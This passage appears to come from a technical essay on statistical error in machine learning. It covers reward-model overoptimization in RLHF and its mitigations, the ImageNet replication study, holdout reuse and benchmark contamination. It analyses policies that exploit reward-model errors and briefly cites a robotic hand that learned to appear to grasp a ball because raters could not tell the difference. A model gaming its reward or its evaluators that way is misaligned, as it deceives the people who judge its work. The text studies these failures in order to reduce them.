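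For a finite set of answers, we can calculate when this can happen. Let ε be the average size of the error, |r̂ − r|, over the distribution that the compared answers come from.

- If every answer has a probability of at least c, no single error can exceed ε/c, and maximizing r̂ gives a regret of at most 2ε/c. For a fixed distribution, a low enough error does therefore guarantee low regret.
- For any fixed ε above zero, however small, some distributions give an answer a probability of only ε/M, and r̂ can then be wrong by M on that answer. If it becomes the top-scoring answer, the regret can be nearly as large as M.

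The guarantee is useless for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so c is practically zero.

Limiting the policy helps more. If the policy makes no answer more than W times as probable as it was among the compared answers, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most Wε, and the policy's regret compared with any other policy under the same limit is at most 2Wε. For best-of-k, W is at most k. In the example, the bound on the average error is 0.07 for k = 10 and 7 for k = 1,000, and the actual errors are 0.07 and 4.4.

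### Staying near the starting policy

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to maximize the average of r̂ minus a coefficient times the divergence from the starting policy. This penalizes large departures but doesn't limit W. A policy can raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 10% with a divergence of only 1.06, which is less than that of best-of-10.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Early stopping can still be valuable, since it may end training before the gold reward declines. But a developer has to know where the gold reward peaks, and can't tell from r̂ alone because it keeps rising past that point.

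### Pessimistic estimates and ensembles

A penalty on divergence treats all departures alike, whereas pessimism penalizes an answer more when its reward is more uncertain. Suppose raters have compared answers A and B many times, and A's reward is higher by 1. They have compared a third answer, Z, with B only once, and Z's reward is 1 lower than B's. Z has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its estimated reward is as high as the class permits, and a policy that maximizes r̂ chooses Z, whose true reward is 2 lower than A's. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, however often raters compare A with B.

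Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that such failures can persist. They construct a choice among four answers in which maximizing the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the regret of a pessimistic policy falls as 1/√n.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It builds a confidence set of weights around the maximum-likelihood estimate and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst weights in the set, much as the newspaper seller guarded against an ambiguity set. The set is wide in directions where the compared answers hardly differed, as with the poorly sampled directions in linear regression. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy's answers, relative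 to some reference answer, but not those of bad answers, which the method avoids by default. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network reward model.

A practical approximation is to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a multiple of their variance. A plain average isn't pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise it. If each of five models has an independent 50% chance of overrating the stock phrase, the lowest score avoids the mistake about 97% of the time. But models trained on the same comparisons may well all make the same mistake, in which case the ensemble gives no protection. Ensembles also need more memory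 and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out.

The evidence for combining reward models is mixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined reward models from successive rounds of training. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. Averaging and taking the lowest score both performed substantially better with 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method in the study.

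### New comparisons on the current policy's answers

That best method was to collect more comparisons on the answers the policy had learned to give. In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues took answers from the latest policy, had a gold model compare them, trained a new reward model on all comparisons so far, and restarted the policy from its original state. The gold reward fell below zero at divergences above about 200 in the first round, but stayed positive in the fourth.

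Pooling the comparisons also makes the sample larger, which would help by itself. But training each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, with no increase in sample size, still gave a large improvement over the first round. So it matters which answers raters compare, as well as how many. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns, because dividing a total distance d into j rounds adds βd ln j to the gold reward if α and β stay the same. Restarting the policy also mattered, because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair.

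Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the same benefit without new labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original one. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds.

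Most of this gain may not come from the reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues also measured the divergence penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To reduce variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so even a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only about 1% more. Reweighting also can't supply information about answers missing from the data, such as those with the stock phrase.

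### Errors that more comparisons would leave in place

Write r_∞ for the reward that the same training would produce from unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, r_raters for the reward that the raters' choices reflect, and r for the intended one. The error in r̂ then has three parts:

r̂ − r = [r̂ − r_∞] + [r_∞ − r_raters] + [r_raters − r].

Only the first is finite-sample error. It includes random mistakes by raters, because these average out. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, but the peak reward still grew with the number of comparisons.

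The second part of the error arises when no reward function in the class matches the raters' preferences on every answer. With unlimited comparisons, training then finds the function that best fits the starting policy's answers, but another function may better fit a later policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues show that RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A larger reward model can reduce this part of the error, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models reached higher gold rewards from the same 90,000 comparisons.

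The third part is bias in the ratings. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball, because its raters could not tell the difference. If raters consistently rate confident answers half a point too high, a reward model trained on a million comparisons will learn that half point more accurately than one trained on a thousand. Experiments with a gold reward cannot detect this error, because the labeler's preferences are correct by definition in them.

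## A new test set for ImageNet

A system may do worse on new data than on an old test set because the new sample is unlucky, because developers fitted their models to the old test set, or because the data changed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had to weigh all three explanations in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they built a new ImageNet test set. They gathered pictures from Flickr, as the original team had done, and paid raters to check the labels under the original instructions. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the 10,000 new images than on the old ones.

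Write A for a model's accuracy, P for the distribution behind the old test set and P′ for the one behind the new set. The fall then splits into three parts:

A(old set) − A(new set) = [A(old set) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(P′)] + [A(P′) − A(new set)].

The left bracket includes any overfitting to the old test set, the middle one is a real shift in distribution, and the right one is the sampling error of the new test set.

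Sampling error is the easiest cause to check. The most accurate model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones. The standard error of the new score is √(0.722 × 0.278/10,000), or 0.45 points. The old set has 50,000 images, so its standard error would be 0.17 points if nobody had used it to choose models. The standard error of the difference is 0.48 points, and the fall of 10.7 points is 22 times as large, so chance is clearly not the main cause. Averaging over many models would not reduce the standard error much, because they are all tested on the same images.

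### How reuse breaks the guarantee

Researchers had tuned and compared models on the old images for almost ten years. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound do not apply directly if people design new classifiers in response to earlier scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 random lists of yes-or-no answers for 10,000 test examples and learns each list's score. The best list will be right about 51.6% of the time. If the competitor reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote over all 1,000, the vote will be right on about 60% of the test examples, although it contains no information about new ones. With 100,000 lists, it would be right on more than 99%. The union bound allows a margin of only 2.3 points at 95% confidence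 for 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, but it doesn't cover the vote, because the vote depends on the scores.

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to get valid answers when each question depends on earlier answers. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which compares a classifier's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Replacing one held-out example then hardly changes the answers, so the analyst's later choices cannot depend much on that example. The guarantee holds for any strategy the analyst uses. However, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of overfitted hypotheses the method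 can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by at least a step η, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. After k submissions, a record of when the improvements happened and what the new scores were takes at most

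B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η)

bits. If the competitor follows a fixed strategy, at most 2ᴮ classifiers could ever come up, whatever the test labels are. That set does not depend on the sample, so the union bound applies to it, much as in the Occam bound.

With 10,000 test examples and the best choice of η, this guarantees at 95% confidence that the leaderboard is within about 16 points of the best submission's true score after 1,000 submissions, and within about 18 points after 100,000. The margin is too wide to be very useful, but it hardly grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. On submissions from a real competition, however, which had overfit little, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as the ordinary method.

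### Evidence that reuse did little harm

If researchers had fitted their models to the old ImageNet test set, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new one, since they followed more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found almost no change in the ranking, and the best model lost less accuracy (10.7 points) than AlexNet, a network from 2012 (12.5 points). Across all models, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points.

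They also describe a simple model that would produce this pattern. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the difficulties in both test sets are normally distributed. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A fall of one third of a unit on this scale predicts new accuracies of 73% for the best model, 43% for AlexNet and 24% for an older method without a neural network. The measured accuracies were 72%, 44% and 24%. A slope above 1 in percentage points can therefore occur even if newer models are no more robust to the change.

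The preserved ranking doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that affects all models equally. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this probably requires a second test set drawn at random from the same distribution as the first. Kaggle competitions have one, since competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data and the final ranking uses a private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two in more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though the public data had been used repeatedly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that public scores predicted the private ranking very well.

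There are several possible reasons. One is that the models people propose are similar, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Like the copied coin-flippers, similar models offer fewer chances to fit noise. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that having many categories reduces the bias. A random guess among 1,000 categories is rarely right, so its score reveals little about the labels. Researchers may also unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, if they mostly build on results that clearly improve on earlier ones.

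Reuse is still not always safe, particularly when the validation set is small. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for training settings and found that fitting the validation data did some harm in about 40% of them.

### How noisy ratings changed the images

Recht and colleagues suspected the way raters had selected the images. Each rater saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked the ones that showed a named object. An image's selection frequency is the share of raters who picked it. Recht and colleagues used it to build three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, and removed mislabeled images by hand:

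| How they chose the images in each category | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the old set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten images with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore depends heavily on selection frequency. The headline results come from the matched set, whose average was closest to the old set's 71%.

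*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was biased. Only about ten raters had judged each image, so the measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true frequency, the share of all potential raters who would pick the image. Suppose an ImageNet image and a new candidate are each picked by seven of ten raters. The ImageNet image has already passed a filter, while the candidates include many poor images, so the candidate's 70% is more likely to be due to luck. In the paper's simple model, true frequencies follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(2, 2) distribution among the candidates. The expected true frequency is then 66.7% for the ImageNet image and 64.3% for the candidate.

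Matching on the measured frequency thus fills the new set with images whose true frequency is too low. With m raters per image, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture in this model:

m/(m + 4) × (ImageNet distribution) + 4/(m + 4) × (candidate distribution).

With ten raters, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered candidates, and with 40 raters, 9% does. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so a larger test set would have the same bias.

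The original ratings could not reveal the problem, because Recht and colleagues had used them to make the two sets match. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each of many fair coins ten times and keeping the ones that land heads every time. Only new flips can distinguish these coins from two-headed ones. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new ratings, with 40 raters per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. The new set's average was thus 4.5 points lower than the old set's, whereas it had been 2 points higher in the original ratings. (Both averages are higher than before, probably because the requirements for raters were stricter.)

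The original ratings also show the bias when different ratings are used for matching and checking. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using five raters and checked the result with the other raters, the average frequency was 2 to 3 points lower than the first five had indicated. The drop in accuracy was 14 points when they matched with five raters, compared with 12 when they used ten.

To estimate how much of the fall this bias explains, they reweighted the new images to have the same selection frequencies as the old ones. This left 5.7 of the original 11.7 points when they used the 40-rater measurements directly. But these measurements are still noisy, so the reweighting has a weaker form of the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for it in two ways:

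- The jackknife recalculates the result with one rater left out at a time and uses the change to estimate the remaining bias. It left 4.6 points.
- A statistical model estimates the distribution of true frequencies by treating the ratings as random draws. It left 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

By the second estimate, finite-sample error in the ratings caused about 8 points of the fall by producing a real shift in the images.

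The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, other differences between the images, and further bias from raters who are generally stricter or more lenient than others. Engstrom and colleagues put the sampling error of the 10,000 images at 0.1% at most and treat it as negligible. But the binomial calculation gives a 95% margin of about 0.9 points, so chance may account for part of the 3.6 points.

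The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so newer models no longer gain more on the new images than on the old ones. They don't gain noticeably less either, as they would if much of their progress had been overfitting. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) mentions that the drop in accuracy on the new images could also arise because the two sets differ in how many images fit several labels.

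### Lucky training runs

Training the same network with a different random seed also changes its test score. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured how much of this variation reflects real differences between networks. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and some runs exceeded 95%. But when he divided the test set into two halves, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

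To estimate the variation on the whole distribution, Jordan first calculated how much the score would vary if each network made its errors independently from one image to the next. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, the variance would be

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Real differences in quality would make a network better or worse on many images at once and so add to the variance. Subtracting 0.145² from 0.149² leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points:

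| Training and test data | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| ImageNet | 0.118 points | 0.034 points |

A developer who picks the best of many seeds by test score is therefore mostly selecting noise. But when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a large language model, on a small dataset, the runs' scores on the distribution had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so picking a good run would help.

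Real shifts increased the variation. The ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.071 points on the distribution behind Recht and colleagues' new images, but between 0.18 and 0.26 points on three deliberately different collections, including one of sketches. By this measure, the new test set is fairly close to the old one. Jordan has no explanation for the pattern, so it is not yet a reliable test for a shift.

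### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Language models raise another problem, called contamination, when their training text includes the test questions. Contamination differs from sampling error, since adding more questions the model has seen would not make the score more accurate. It also goes further than the reuse of ImageNet's test set, where researchers learned from scores but generally did not train on the test images.

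Contamination can raise test scores substantially. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, a 2025 paper, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. For one model, the most intensive training raised accuracy by 6.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and by 32.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The models' loss on unrelated text hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the contamination.

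Researchers have also rebuilt MMLU as MMLU-CF, with strict measures against contamination. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), models score lower on the new version and their ranking changes, whereas the ranking on ImageNet hardly changed. Contamination could explain this if some models had seen more of the old questions than others. But the new questions may also be harder or suit some models better, so the drop in scores does not measure contamination alone.

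A different approach is to keep the problems and change the wording. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 language models on mathematics problems and on versions that another model had rephrased. Only o1-mini showed a notable difference, scoring 4.0 points higher on the original wording with a margin of 3.6. This difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the number of models. Even without contamination, there is about a 43% chance that at least one of 12 independent comparisons exceeds such a margin. The comparison also cannot show how the models would do on new problems, since only the wording changed.

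### Checks for a fall in accuracy

The first check is a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. For accuracies a and b on independent samples of n and m examples, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m).

A fall in accuracy of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. When two models are compared on the same examples, only the examples that exactly one of them gets right should count. If models with accuracies of 80% and 81% differ in this way on 5% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.22 points. The formula for independent samples would give 0.56 points, which would make a clear difference look like noise.

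If the drop in score is too large to be chance, a second sample from the same source can help tell whether reuse or a shift caused it. The safest way to get one is to collect more data than necessary at the start, divide it at random and keep one part unused. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and using each for validation after its round is over. If a model scores worse on the unused part than on the used part by more than chance can explain, the cause is reuse or contamination, because random division rules out a systematic shift between the parts. Collecting new data later by the same procedure doesn't rule out such a shift, as the ImageNet case shows.

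For data collected separately, a two-sample test checks whether both samples could come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and measures its accuracy on unseen examples, because a flexible classifier can separate any two samples it was trained on. With 5,000 unseen examples from each source, accuracy above 50.8% is evidence of a difference at the 5% level. Another version measures a distance between the samples, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, then repeatedly shuffles which examples count as old and new and measures the distance again. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the samples probably come from different distributions.

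These tests can detect harmless differences, such as newer cameras, and can miss ones that matter. To check whether a known difference explains the fall, one can reweight the new sample to match the old one, using measurements that played no part in selecting the examples. If no second sample is available, *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) offers a test that needs only the original test set. It alters the test images slightly, in ways designed to cause errors, and reweights the results to get a second estimate of the same error rate. A large enough difference between the two estimates indicates that the model has overfitted the test set.
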